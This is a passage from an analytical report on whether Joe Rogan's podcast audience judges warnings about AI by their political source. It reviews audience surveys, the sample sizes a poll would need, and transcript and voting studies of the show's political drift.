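# How Joe Rogan's audience reads warnings about AI

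## The show, the claim and how it could be tested

*The Joe Rogan Experience* is an American talk podcast that Joe Rogan, a comedian and commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts promotion, has hosted since December 2009. The show has passed 2,500 episodes. The Week (2024) reported that Rogan records two or three episodes a week, typically with a single guest. The conversations are unscripted and often run well past two hours. Guests come from "disparate areas of popular culture" (Bozzi, *Platforming the Joe Rogan Experience*), including comedy, sports, science, technology and politics. Some of them have warned that artificial intelligence could do great harm, and how the audience takes such warnings is an open question.

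The show is still the most popular podcast in the United States by most measures, but no longer by all of them. In 2025 it ranked first on Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts. In 2026 it again led Spotify's US and global charts. It had topped the global chart for seven years in a row (Stern, 2026, *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed*). On Apple's US chart it fell to third, behind *Crime Junkie* and *The Daily* (Backus, 2026, *Joe Rogan's podcast drops in rankings as he takes aim at Trump*). YouTube ranked it second by American watch time (Boykin-Patterson, 2026, *Joe Rogan Dethroned on YouTube by Podcaster Half His Age*).

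Each of these companies counts only its own users, and Apple has relatively few. Apple Podcasts is the main platform for 9% of weekly podcast listeners, compared with 17% for Spotify and a larger share for YouTube, according to Edison Research figures in TALKERS's *Edison* (2026). Edison Research also ranks shows by how many weekly podcast listeners they reach, and Rogan is first on its list for the third quarter of 2026. Podnews published that list as *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), but the quarter in that headline is wrong.

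It is hard to say how many people listen to the show. It has 21.2 million YouTube subscribers. It also has 18 million followers on Spotify, more than any other show there, according to *Spotify and Joe Rogan Continue Partnership With New Multiyear Deal* (Cobb, 2026). Some people may be counted in both figures, and some may not listen. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans had heard of the show and 12% said they regularly got news from it.

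Long episodes may make listeners more trusting. Petrova (2026), in *Listening to Joe Rogan was a stronger predictor of a Trump vote*, sets out the usual explanation. A host who tells stories and thinks aloud for hours seems unrehearsed, and listeners start to feel that they know the host. Media researchers call this one-sided bond parasocial, and people who feel it tend to be less on guard against persuasion. Some of the goodwill may pass to the guest. Petrova mentions undecided young voters who told reporters after the 2024 election that a three-hour interview had made the candidate seem normal. That evidence is anecdotal, and the study Petrova was reporting on did not test the mechanism. If the explanation is roughly right, though, listeners judge a guest partly by Rogan's reaction, and they take his nodding along to a warning as something close to a friend's endorsement.

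### The claim and its terms

In this report, an AI warning is any public statement that AI could cause serious harm, from job loss and surveillance to human extinction. The claim to be tested is that Rogan's listeners judge these warnings partly by the political side they seem to come from. If this is right, listeners welcome warnings aimed at big technology companies or the government and distrust warnings that sound like arguments for regulation, censorship or control by an elite.

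The two halves of the claim can conflict. Many warnings about AI companies end with a call for the government to restrain them, so a listener who dislikes both Google and federal agencies has reason to welcome part of the warning and resent the rest. The claim leaves unclear which reaction would be stronger. A fair test therefore has to separate whom a warning blames from the remedy it proposes.

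Suppose three guests on the show each say exactly these words: "Within ten years AI will be running our banks, our power grid and our weapons, and nobody will know how to switch it off." One is a Democratic senator, one is a Republican senator, and one is an engineer who has just quit a large AI company.

A *source cue* is information about who is speaking, or who endorses a view, that people use as a shortcut in judging that view. Few listeners can check how hard a future AI would be to switch off, but they can all tell whether the speaker is a senator or an engineer. Even a listener who had never heard of either party could reasonably give the engineer more weight, because the engineer has seen the systems from the inside and has given up a salary.

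A *political signal* is the information a statement gives about the speaker's political side, apart from its claims about the world. The two senators differ in almost nothing but that signal, since neither is likely to know much more about AI than the other. The engineer also differs from them in expertise. So if Rogan's listeners believed the Republican and doubted the Democrat, politics would be the obvious explanation. Believing the engineer and doubting the Democrat would prove little about politics, because expertise could also explain it.

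Wording can also signal which side a speaker is on. A *frame* is how a speaker presents a warning, including whom they blame and what remedy they suggest. If the engineer adds, "They know this, and they're doing it anyway because it will make them trillions," the blame falls on a handful of companies. If the engineer instead adds, "That's why we need a federal agency to license these systems, and rules against AI misinformation," a listener who thinks of "misinformation" as a censor's word may place the engineer on the left, even though the speaker and the size of the danger haven't changed.

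Sides are harder to identify when people are *heterodox*, meaning that their mix of views fits neither party's standard positions. Rogan, for example, endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 but has since attacked the administration over tariffs, immigration raids and the war with Iran. In December 2026, as Backus reported, he told listeners, "I'd never even voted Republican until this whole Trump thing." For a heterodox listener, the division that matters may be between insiders and outsiders. Populist rhetoric sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Its left and right versions blame different elites, and the engineer's remark about trillions would fit in either.

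If "side" can mean a party in one case and outsider status in another, every possible reaction confirms the claim. To keep the claim testable, "side" has to mean left or right, Democrat or Republican, and the idea that listeners simply favor outsiders has to be a separate, competing explanation.

### What a listener may be rejecting

A listener who groans at the Democratic senator could be rejecting the claim that AI is dangerous, the proposed remedy or the senator personally. *Risk belief* is how dangerous a person thinks AI is. *Policy preference* is what that person wants the government to do about it. *Trust in the messenger* is whether that person thinks the speaker is honest and knows the subject.

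Support for a law and contempt for a guest are both unreliable measures of how much a listener fears AI. A truck driver who expects AI to take his job, and perhaps to do much worse, can still think the senator is a fraud and the proposed agency is a power grab. In a poll that asked only about the agency, he would seem relaxed about AI. Another listener may find talk of runaway machines silly but back a harsh law because it would hurt companies they dislike.

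The claim therefore has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, political signals change how dangerous listeners think AI is. In the weak version, the signals change only whom listeners trust and which remedies they will accept. The wrong messenger reduces support for a particular law if the weak version is right, but may leave people less worried about AI than they were before the episode if the strong version is right.

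### What should happen if the claim is right

The simplest prediction is that listeners should respond differently to the same warning when different people deliver it. The senators provide the clearest test, because their words and expertise are the same and only the party changes. But the audience is politically mixed, so a researcher has to look at each political group separately. If Republican listeners preferred the Republican and an equal number of Democratic listeners preferred the Democrat by the same margin, the two effects would cancel in the overall average, and the messenger would seem not to matter.

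Reactions should also change when party leaders change sides. If a Republican president who had opposed rules for AI came out in favor of them, Republican-leaning listeners should warm to the rules even if nothing about AI had changed. In practice something usually has, because leaders tend to change position when there is news about AI. The same news reaches the public, so it could also explain the shift in opinion. An audience that trusts Rogan more than it trusts any politician might wait to hear what he thinks of the reversal.

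The last prediction is that the audience's response to a warning should depend more on who is blamed than on the size of the danger. One warning might say that a technology giant is secretly selling people's conversations with its chatbot, and another that AI could kill everyone and nobody in particular is at fault. Extinction is a far greater danger, but if the claim is right, the audience should be more receptive to the privacy warning because it blames a company they already resent.

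However, whether danger or blame seems to "matter more" depends on how widely each is varied. A researcher who compares a data leak with extinction, but only changes the villain from one software company to another, varies the danger far more than the blame and will probably find that danger matters more. Different choices could give the opposite result. A more modest test is whether changing the villain affects listeners' reactions at every level of danger, and by how much.

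### Two rival accounts

A simpler explanation is that listeners respond to the danger itself. They consider how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how good the evidence looks, and they give weight to speakers who know the subject. If so, their worry should rise after a frightening incident or a sudden jump in what AI can do, whoever is president.

The other rival explanation is that listeners may distrust all powerful institutions, regardless of party. *Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity* (2025), a preprint based on two national surveys, describes the audience in similar terms, as people united across party lines by a shared distrust of institutions. If this explanation is right, AI companies, federal agencies and both senators would all start at a disadvantage, while the engineer would benefit from having walked out.

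The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| Situation | Listeners judge by political side | Listeners judge the danger itself | Listeners distrust all powerful institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democratic and a Republican senator give the same warning | Each group of listeners favors its own side's senator | The party makes little difference | Listeners doubt both senators |
| A party leader reverses position on AI rules | The leader's supporters follow | Views stay put unless there is news about AI | Views stay put, or listeners grow more cynical about the leader |
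| A speaker blames a different villain for the same danger | Reactions depend on the villain's politics | Reactions barely change | Any powerful villain gets a warm hearing |

The evidence that is easiest to find doesn't distinguish political judgment from general distrust. Applause for a guest who attacks Google fits both explanations, as does anger at a plan for a federal AI agency. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether listeners treat the two senators differently and whether they follow a leader who reverses course. Neither explanation has to hold for everyone, since an audience of millions could easily include people of each type.

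### Which evidence can test which prediction

Experiments give the cleanest test of whether the messenger matters. A researcher writes one warning, attributes it to different speakers at random and compares readers' answers, ideally to separate questions about risk, policy and trust. The researcher can also independently vary what the warning says about blame and about danger. However, the people who take part in such experiments are mostly not Rogan's listeners, and reading a paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for listening to three hours of talk.

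The broadcasts provide the realism that experiments lack, showing which warnings the audience heard, whom the guests blamed and how Rogan responded. But guests also differ in expertise, charm and proposed remedy, so comparing two episodes can't isolate the effect of a guest's politics. In December 2026, Boykin-Patterson reported, Rogan said on air that he was done hosting politicians, so comparisons between them may also become rarer. Listeners' comments add reactions in their own words and are useful for studying whom they blame, but commenters are a small, self-selected group.

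To test whether reactions follow party leaders, a researcher needs the dates on which leaders changed position and responses to the same poll question from before and after. National polls can provide these responses for Republicans and Democrats. There appears to be no published survey of Rogan's listeners about AI risk, so a researcher would have to infer their reactions from the party results, using audience surveys that show how many listeners belong to each party or to none.

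Research on the show and voting bears on this less directly. It has to deal with *selection*, because people choose what they listen to and Rogan's listeners may have differed from others before they tuned in. *From Punchlines to Politics* (2025), by Huma Rasheed and colleagues, combines an analysis of transcripts with a survey. Petrova explains that the team adjusted its voting results for party, past vote and other media habits. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (2026), by Ash, Galletta and colleagues, tries to get around selection by using the timing and location of UFC events, on the reasoning that these can expose people to Rogan for reasons unrelated to their politics. Neither study concerns AI, but both can help show whether listeners' politics shift with the show or had already shifted before they started listening.

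## Surveys of who listens to Joe Rogan

Pollsters have profiled Rogan's audience several times since 2022 and have consistently found it to be mostly male and fairly young. Their estimates of how Republican it is differ, partly because they have counted different people as listeners.

Morning Consult, a polling company, used the loosest definition of Rogan's audience. In February 2022 it asked 4,420 US adults whether they were avid fans of Rogan, casual fans or not fans. About one in ten chose "avid" and just over two in ten chose "casual," according to Morning Consult's *Few Politicians Have Appeared on Joe Rogan’s Podcast*. Because the question was about Rogan himself, the fans could have included people who knew him only as a UFC commentator. Huma Rasheed's team asked about the podcast in an early 2025 survey of 1,600 adults, and nearly 10% listened at least occasionally, Petrova reported.

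Other pollsters have looked for people who treat the show as a source of news. The 12% in Pew's March 2025 survey picked the show from a list of 30 news sources as one they regularly used. Someone who listens for the comedians and skips the politics might well not have picked it. Gallup and the Kettering Foundation, which studies democracy, used a stricter test in a 2025 survey of more than 20,000 adults. *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy*, by Miljanich and Lall, analyzes the roughly 1,000 respondents who named a podcaster or online influencer as one of their top news sources. Only some of them are Rogan's listeners. People who rely on a comedian's podcast for news are probably more political than its casual listeners, so these two surveys are likely to describe a more partisan audience than Rogan's as a whole.

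In a Morning Consult survey, men made up 72% of Rogan's avid fans and 42% of non-fans (UnHerd, 2022). Of the avid fans, 46% were aged 18 to 34 and a quarter were Hispanic, compared with 26% and 15% of non-fans. The groups differed much less by class. Household incomes were similar, and nearly seven in ten people in both groups had no college education. Differences between listeners' opinions and the public's may therefore have more to do with being a young man than with Rogan.

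### How Republican the audience is

In Morning Consult's survey, 46% of Rogan's avid fans were Republicans and 23% were Democrats. Of these fans, 48% had not voted for Trump in 2020, but that figure probably includes people who didn't vote at all as well as Biden voters. The survey predates Rogan's endorsement of Trump, which came on the eve of the 2024 election. In 2020, Rogan had said he would vote for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator.

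More recent figures from Edison Research suggest a similar balance. *Is Joe Rogan Really Turning on Trump?* (Roy and Sabgir, 2026) reports that about 54% of the audience are independents or Democrats, so at most about 46% are Republicans. Edison also estimates that the show reaches 26 million Americans a week.

Pew's data suggest an audience much further to the right. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) used a November 2025 survey of 10,357 adults to sort people into nine groups based on their answers to 30 questions about values, ignoring party. Pew Research Center's *How voting, political participation and news sources differ across political typology groups* (2026) gives the share of each group that had named Rogan's show as a regular news source in March 2025. Multiplying that share by the group's size, which Pew Research Center (2026) also published, gives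 a rough breakdown of the show's news audience.

| Pew group | Share of US adults | Share of the group that regularly gets news from Rogan | Approximate share of Rogan's news audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Apologies Right | 9% | 42% | 31% |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | 6% | 4% |
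| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Loyal Liberals and Leftward Progressives | 17% | 1% | 1% |

No Apologies Right and Faith First Conservatives are Trump's firmest supporters. Together they make up 21% of adults but about 57% of the people who regularly get news from Rogan. The four groups left of center make up 47% of adults but about 13% of that audience.

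Edison and Pew could both be right, because many people who lean Republican don't call themselves Republicans. According to Pew Research Center's *Unconventional Right* (2026), 44% of the Unconventional Right identify as Republicans and another 31% only lean Republican. If Edison counts leaners as independents, as seems likely, many of its 54% are on the right. Listeners who call themselves independent aren't necessarily open to both sides.

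Rogan's attacks on the administration may have changed his audience since Pew asked about news sources, less than two months after Trump's second inauguration. People who follow politics through podcasts still lean toward Trump. In June 2026, 54% of them approved of his performance, compared with 38% of all adults, according to Marquette Law School polling cited in *The manosphere stars who helped Trump win are losing their shine* (Scribner, 2026). The 54% figure covers listeners of all political podcasts, including those whose hosts still support him.

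In *Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity*, Dominik Stecula, Dannagal Young, Michael Wagner and Dhavan Shah concluded that Rogan's audience is united across party lines and found that its members share distinctive attitudes toward gender and race. They used two national samples of randomly selected adults, with 2,907 people in October 2022 and 1,000 in November 2023. Both samples predate Rogan's endorsement of Trump, so the conclusion about party may fit the audience of 2023 better than the present one. It is also compatible with a mostly Republican audience, whose members could still have more in common on matters other than party.

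Trust in Rogan is less divided by party than regular listening is. In a survey of 3,001 men published in November 2026, 49% said they trusted him, more than trusted anyone else on the list, and 41% of Democratic men did (Herrnstadt, 2026, *Joe Rogan’s Massive Influence Over Men Revealed in New Study*). Republicans are also more likely to trust his show than to get news from it regularly. Pew found in 2025 that 22% of them regularly got news from it (quoted by Hanania in *Conservatives Still Don't Read, but Now Listen to Rogan*). *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*, from Coast 93.1, reports that 31% trusted it, second only to Fox News at 56%.

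Other polls are less favorable to Rogan. Roy and Sabgir cite a 2025 poll of men aged 18 to 29 who knew of him, in which 39% liked and trusted his views, 25% didn't trust him and another 25% disliked his content. His favorability among young men has fallen by 11 points, according to a Democratic polling project that Scribner cites. None of these polls was limited to his listeners, who presumably trust him more.

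### Whether "heterodox" is the right word

If Rogan's listeners are heterodox, they should differ from other Republicans on particular issues. The group most likely to do so is the Unconventional Right, who make up about 18% of his news audience. On immigration they mostly agree with other conservatives, and 57% say that undocumented immigrants should have no legal way to stay. They are also more likely than Americans overall to say it isn't important to avoid language that other people find offensive (47% compared with 29%).

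They differ from the two groups to their right on several other issues:

- **Abortion:** 56% want it legal in all or most cases, compared with 26% of No Apologies Right and 16% of Faith First Conservatives.
- **Guns:** 24% are comfortable with people openly carrying guns in public, compared with 70% and 55%.
- **NATO:** 52% have a favorable opinion of it, compared with 20% and 25%.
- **Health care:** They split almost evenly, 48% to 51%, on whether the government has a responsibility to provide health insurance.

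Their support for Trump is weaker too. In April 2026, 53% approved of his performance, down from 78% just after the inauguration. If listeners take their cues on AI from Trump, he should have less influence on this group than he did a year earlier. However, fewer than one in five of the Unconventional Right get news from Rogan, and those who do may not be typical of the group.

Most of the news audience comes from more orthodox groups. Among the No Apologies Right, 90% approve of Trump's performance, 82% oppose legal status for undocumented immigrants and 73% want abortion illegal in all or most cases. Faith First Conservatives hold the first two views almost as widely and are even more opposed to abortion. Kiley and colleagues describe five of the nine groups, from the Unconventional Right to the Left-Out Left, as politically mixed. Those five make up 62% of American adults but only about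 42% of Rogan's news audience. The people who get their news from Rogan seem less heterodox than the country as a whole. Occasional listeners may be more mixed, but Pew's question leaves many of them out.

People can also be at odds with politics in general while agreeing with their party on every issue. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Adam Enders described an "anti-establishment" outlook that combines populism, conspiracy thinking and a tendency to see politics as good against evil. Enders and his colleagues found it unrelated to whether people were on the left or right. A listener could therefore hold standard Republican views on immigration, guns and abortion and still despise politicians, parties and the press.

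Pew's groups fit that description fairly well. The No Apologies Right, the most orthodox of Rogan's main groups, are skeptical of politicians' motives, while the Unconventional Right are relatively trusting. But being on the right makes far more difference than cynicism to whether people regularly get news from Rogan. Only 1% of Leftward Progressives do, though they are fairly cynical about politicians, and the share is the same among Loyal Liberals, who are not.

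### Whom listeners distrust

The claim about AI warnings depends on whom listeners distrust. Besides distrust of institutions, Stecula and his colleagues found "epistemic skepticism," roughly doubt about what experts and official sources claim to know, and conspiracism, the habit of explaining events by secret plots. PsyPost's *Listening to Joe Rogan predicts belief in extraterrestrial UFOs, study finds* reports a similar result from a separate study. Listening to Rogan was the second-strongest predictor of believing in extraterrestrial UFOs, while listening to podcasts in general made no difference. The show may encourage the belief, or believers may seek out a host who often talks about UFOs.

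Gallup found that only 37% of Rogan's listeners thought voting was a very effective way to influence the government, compared with 51% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats. The presence of some Democrats in his audience therefore can't explain the gap between his listeners and Republicans, although a large number of disillusioned independents might. Only 10% of Rogan's listeners thought nonviolent protest was very effective, about the same as Republicans.

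On other questions, Gallup combined Rogan's listeners with the followers of Tucker Carlson, Megyn Kelly, Glenn Beck and Tim Pool, all of whom have right-leaning audiences. In this combined group, 33% agreed that officials are held accountable to the law and the Constitution, compared with 48% of Republicans. Forty percent strongly agreed that people with radical views should be able to protest peacefully, compared with 28% of Republicans. However, Miljanich and Lall report no substantial difference between influencers' audiences and other people of the same political leaning in trust in election workers or ratings of key democratic institutions. Rogan's own listeners could differ from the average of the five audiences.

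Only 12% of Rogan's British listeners trust newspapers to tell the truth, compared with 29% of British men and 25% of British women, according to YouGov. British newspapers and politics differ too much from America's to assume the same is true of his American listeners, and the comparison with British men doesn't account for the audience's youth. An Emerson poll found that 61% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in national news organizations, according to The Independent's *Americans still have an insane amount of trust in Joe Rogan*. There appears to be no matching figure for Rogan's American listeners.

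Their other news habits suggest that their distrust is selective. Among the No Apologies Right, 73% regularly get news from Fox News, 9% from CNN and 4% from *The New York Times*. Fox is as established as its rivals, so people who distrusted all powerful media companies would presumably avoid it too. The pattern fits better with people judging outlets by their politics. However, Pew's figures describe the whole group, and the 42% who follow Rogan might watch less Fox than the others.

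Vaccination is the closest thing to a measure of the audience's trust in science. By February 2022, when Rogan was giving vaccine skeptics a sympathetic hearing, 55% of avid fans had received a COVID-19 vaccine, a smaller share than among non-fans but still a majority. Some had probably been vaccinated before hearing those episodes, and others may have needed the vaccine for work. Even so, the figure gives reason to doubt that the audience simply does what the show seems to recommend.

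No published survey appears to report how much Rogan's listeners trust technology companies. This is a serious gap because the idea that they welcome warnings about big technology companies assumes that they already dislike those companies. YouGov's British figures suggest some enthusiasm for business and new technology. Sixty-one percent of listeners would love to start their own business, compared with 40% of men, and 30% think cryptocurrencies are the future of online payments, compared with 20% of men. Someone can like Bitcoin and still dislike Google, but the surveys better support the idea that listeners would be wary of a government remedy than the idea that they would enjoy an attack on a technology company.

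### What a poll about AI would need

No poll of Rogan's listeners about AI seems to exist. Adding a question to an ordinary national survey would reveal little about their views, because too few of them would answer it.

Take a survey of 1,600 adults, the size of Rasheed's. If a tenth of them listen to Rogan, that is about 160 people. Suppose half of those 160 say that AI is very dangerous. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

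1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 160) ≈ 0.077

or nearly 8 percentage points. The true share among all listeners could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Pollsters also weight their results, counting some people more heavily to make up for groups that are hard to reach, and this usually widens the margin. If 57% of listeners and 50% of everyone else called AI very dangerous, the gap could easily be chance.

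Testing for political judgment is harder because it means comparing Republican listeners with Democratic ones. With the party split that Morning Consult found, the 160 listeners would include about 74 Republicans and 37 Democrats. The gap between the two groups would have to reach about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. To distinguish a 10-point gap from chance, a pollster would need about 630 listeners, which would mean surveying more than 6,000 adults. Pew and Gallup have both run larger surveys than that.

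Suppose that, in an experiment, a researcher showed half of each party's listeners a warning from a Republican senator and the other half the same warning from a Democratic senator. Measuring how differently Republican and Democratic listeners respond to the change of senator, with the same precision, would take about four times as many listeners, or roughly 2,500.

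## Transcript and voting studies of the move toward Trump

Rogan supported Bernie Sanders in 2020 and endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and young American men moved to the right over roughly the same years. Rogan may have led his listeners to the right, he may have moved along with them, or conservatives may have replaced liberals who stopped listening. Only in the first case would listeners be taking political cues from Rogan, and they might then take cues from him on AI too.

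Ash and colleagues used transcripts to track the politics of Rogan's show, then used voting records to test whether young men's votes had changed as the show's politics did.

### How the show's politics changed

The team collected transcripts of episodes from December 2011 to August 2025 and cut them into 466,328 segments of 256 words. Each segment began 128 words after the one before, so a remark cut off at the end of one segment would usually appear whole in the next. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini then labeled every segment by following two sets of written instructions.

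The first set asked whether a segment mentioned Trump or Sanders and whether it made him look better or worse overall. The second asked about political slant. It told the model to classify populist talk as left or right mainly by whom the speaker blamed. Blaming billionaires or corporations counted as left populism, while blaming the media, universities, government agencies or scientific experts counted as right populism. Talk that took a side without pitting the people against an elite counted as ordinary liberal or conservative opinion.

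Only about 8.5% of Rogan's segments were politically slanted. Another 72% had no politics, and the rest touched on politics without clearly favoring a side. On the nine cable news programs the team used for comparison, between a third and two-thirds of segments were slanted. In a separate count by topic, US politics took up 6.3% of Rogan's segments, combat sports 8.6%, and science and technology, which includes AI, 3.7%.

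Left populism was the most common slant until 2021, when right populism overtook it, later peaking around the 2024 election. Each cable program, by contrast, kept the same dominant slant in at least 81% of months. Episodes favorable on balance to Sanders were most common around the 2016 and 2020 elections, and those favorable to Trump around the 2024 election. Over the whole period, however, segments critical of Trump outnumbered favorable ones by nearly five to one.

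The model's labels are rough, matching the researchers' own on only 52% of the 50 segments they classified by hand. Random mistakes would tend to blur a trend and are unlikely to have created one, but two other problems could have exaggerated Rogan's change. The researchers instructed the model not to attribute statements to particular speakers, so a new mix of guests would look the same as a change of mind by Rogan. The pandemic also changed what people were discussing. A host who complained about drug companies in 2019 and about public health officials in 2021 would have moved from left to right on this measure, even if his distrust of powerful people was the same.

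The coding rule also shows why AI warnings are hard to place politically. A guest who accused AI companies of deceiving the public for profit would probably count as left-populist, especially if he wanted the government to break them up. A guest who accused officials of using AI rules to control speech would count as right-populist. But Rogan's mostly right-leaning audience reportedly welcomes attacks on both targets. If so, listeners wouldn't necessarily see a guest who blames a corporation as left-wing.

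### Using UFC events to measure the show's influence

Ash and colleagues used UFC events to avoid selection bias. Rogan is the UFC's best-known commentator, so an event in a city should draw local attention to him.

To check this, they used records from 2022 to 2025 from Luth Research, which tracks what the members of a large panel watch on YouTube and play on Spotify. Rogan was the most-consumed political or news creator in the records. Men accounted for 83% of the time spent on his content, and for 88.5% among people aged 28 or younger.

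People aged 19 to 28 accounted for only 17% of the total hours, and the median age of the audience was 35. The young people who consumed any Rogan content averaged 2.2 hours each, less than the length of many episodes. The voting results below concern young men, who do about 15% of the listening.

In the 150 days after a local UFC event, a young man's chance of watching or listening to Rogan on a given day rose by almost half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups. That is a large proportional rise, because fewer than 1% of everyone in the sample watched or listened to him on an average day. Google searches for Rogan also rose in the host area during the quarter of the event, with no clear increase in the next quarter.

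The team then tested whether the events changed votes. They used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much something changed in places where an event happened with how much it changed elsewhere. They applied it to the gap between the shares of men and women who voted in the Republican primary, among everyone who voted in either major party's primary.

Suppose that gap among young voters in a county that hosts a UFC event grows from 8 points to 13 by the next primary. The 5-point rise could be unrelated to the fights, since the gap has been widening nationally. If the gap grew by 3 points in counties without an event, the host county's extra change is 2 points.

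Even those 2 points might be misleading. UFC may prefer to hold events in booming cities, for example, and the boom might be making men of all ages more Republican. So the researchers made the same comparison for older voters and subtracted the result. If the gap among older voters rose by 1 point in the host county and didn't change elsewhere, the calculation is

(5 − 3) − (1 − 0) = 1 percentage point

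and that single point is the estimated effect on young men. It is a fair estimate only if nothing else that was special to young men was changing in the host counties at the same time.

### What happened in the primaries

The researchers used voter records from 2000 to 2024 and counted a county as exposed if it hosted a UFC event in the two years before a primary. For many years, the gap between men and women was about 7.5 points at all ages, but among voters under 29 it had almost doubled by 2024.

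Local UFC events widened the gap between young men and young women by about 2.5 points in the 2024 primaries, when the researchers treat Rogan as backing Trump. The events narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points in the 2016 and 2020 primaries, when he backed Sanders, as young men moved toward the Democratic primary. The estimate across all elections was −0.8 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Averaging the years without regard to Rogan's views would therefore have suggested that he had no influence.

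These figures show which party's primary people voted in, and a person can vote against Trump in the Republican primary. They also cover only people who turned out, so the gap could widen because young men changed their minds or because young men who were already Republican became more likely to vote.

The figures also do not track the same listeners from Sanders to Trump. A man who was 25 during the 2016 primaries was 33 in 2024, too old for the group the researchers counted as young. So the young men who moved toward Sanders and those who moved toward Trump were mostly different people. Rogan could have influenced both groups even if no one changed sides with him.

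The size of the effect is a little hard to reconcile with the viewing data. An increase of 0.48 percentage points a day for 150 days comes to about 0.7 extra days of watching Rogan per young man. The show would have to be remarkably persuasive for so little exposure to widen the gap by 2.5 points. A small number of men could have become devoted listeners, but the increase in viewing faded after about five months, whereas the voting estimate covers two years. The viewing data also begin too late to show whether UFC events raised young men's listening in the Sanders years. The only data for those years are Google searches, which Google doesn't break down by age or sex.

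The timing of Rogan's endorsement is another difficulty. Ash and colleagues describe the 2024 contests as Trump-endorsed, but Rogan did not endorse Trump until the eve of the November election, months after the primaries. He had once called Trump an "existential threat to democracy itself" and had declined several invitations to host him, according to the Survey Center on American Life's *What Trump’s Appearance on Joe Rogan’s Podcast Says About the Gender Divide* (2024). If the show influenced primary voters, it did so through its general drift to the right and warmer talk about Trump.

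### Could UFC itself explain the result?

Trump regularly attends UFC events. Young men might have moved toward him because they saw a crowd cheer him at a fight, regardless of anything Rogan said.

The researchers answer that if UFC simply pushed its fans toward Trump, its events should never have moved young men toward the Democrats, as they did in the Sanders years. This is a good reply to the idea that UFC has always had the same pro-Trump effect, but a weaker one if UFC's connection to Trump became more important after 2020. In that case, Rogan could explain the movement toward Sanders, and UFC could explain some or all of the later movement toward Trump.

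The team also ran a series of checks to see whether the pattern appeared where it shouldn't:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Primaries in the same periods without Rogan's favored candidate | No effect |
| Presidential primaries before Rogan backed anyone | No effect |
| UFC events held after the primary instead of before it | No effect |
| NASCAR races and boxing matches | Small estimates, with no switch between parties |
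| Distance from the event | Effects broadly strongest nearby |
| A four-year window, exposure by zip code and stricter controls for local demographics | Same direction as the main results |

Together, these checks make it less likely that the result is a coincidence, that any big sporting event has this effect, or that young men in the host counties were already moving in the same direction. But a growing connection between UFC and Trump would produce the same pattern, because its effect would appear only when Trump was running and only after a UFC event, and would be strongest near the arena.

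Ash and colleagues don't report how UFC events where Rogan commentated compare with events where he didn't, or how events Trump attended compare with those he missed. Either comparison would be more informative. The Trump result also comes from a single primary season, so anything else unusual about young men in UFC cities in 2024 could have affected it. The pattern as a whole is stronger evidence that Rogan moved some young voters than the Trump result alone.

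### What a survey of voters can add

Rasheed's team also studied transcripts, but sorted them by subject rather than by political side, using software to find 45 recurring topics in 2,175 episodes broadcast between December 2009 and December 2024. Petrova reports that sexual jokes and crude humor declined over the years, while talk about elections, foreign policy and free speech increased markedly from around 2016. Personal stories connected the topics, so a conversation could move smoothly from someone's childhood to a war.

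The software grouped conversations about vaccines with those about fitness, apparently because people on the show discussed vaccines in terms of personal health more than public policy. This is relevant to warnings about science and technology because a subject that divides politicians doesn't always sound political on Rogan's show.

The second part of *From Punchlines to Politics* is a survey of 1,600 adults. In it, listening to Rogan was a stronger predictor of a 2024 vote for Trump than party identification or watching Fox News, and only a 2020 vote for Trump was a stronger predictor. The researchers adjusted for party, past votes, media habits, age, income, education and interest in government.

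Adjusting for past votes addresses the objection that Rogan's listeners had been Trump voters all along, but it doesn't account for people who were changing for some other reason. A man might have voted for Biden in 2020, become angry about pandemic rules or rising prices, and begun listening to Rogan in 2023 because Rogan was angry too. He would appear in the survey as a listener who had switched to Trump, even though the show hadn't caused the switch. The same would be true of a man who hadn't voted in 2020 and was already drifting to the right.

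The researchers interviewed people once, after the election, so they couldn't tell whether listening to Rogan or supporting Trump came first. The sample also included only about 160 listeners. Petrova notes that testing whether the show changes votes would require an experiment or repeated interviews with the same people over several years.

There is some evidence that the audience supported Trump before Rogan did. In a survey that the Survey Center on American Life published on October 25, 2024, before Rogan had endorsed anyone, 72% of voters who liked Rogan had a favorable view of Trump, and 19% had a favorable view of Kamala Harris. Rogan's later endorsement can't explain those views. However, people who like Rogan aren't necessarily regular listeners, and the show's earlier drift to the right could have influenced those who were.

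*Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), which Scribner attributes to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, combined two sets of survey data with 36,659 podcast episodes from 2024. The researchers concluded that men and women choose podcasts more for masculine or feminine subject matter than for ideology, and then hear different political messages. For example, a young man who listens for discussion of fighting might also hear about the border. However, podcasts seemed to account for only a small part of the growing gap between young men and young women. This is consistent with a real effect in UFC cities, because a shift of 2.5 points in some counties would add less than that to the national gap.

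### Why NYU researchers found a balanced show

In Good Authority's *The Joe Rogan of the left, right, and center*, Melina Much and three colleagues at NYU reported that most of Rogan's 2024 episodes fell left of center, which seems hard to reconcile with a right-wing turn.

The researchers had Google's Gemini model pick out political statements by hosts and guests and score each one from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). Research assistants checked a subset of the scores, and the team then combined the scores into one per episode. An episode with the Democratic senator John Fetterman leaned liberal, partly because he talked about local income inequality. An episode with the comedian Bridget Phetasy, in which she and Rogan agreed that no American should go hungry, also leaned liberal. An episode with Riley Gaines, a former college swimmer who campaigns against transgender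 athletes in women's sports, leaned conservative.

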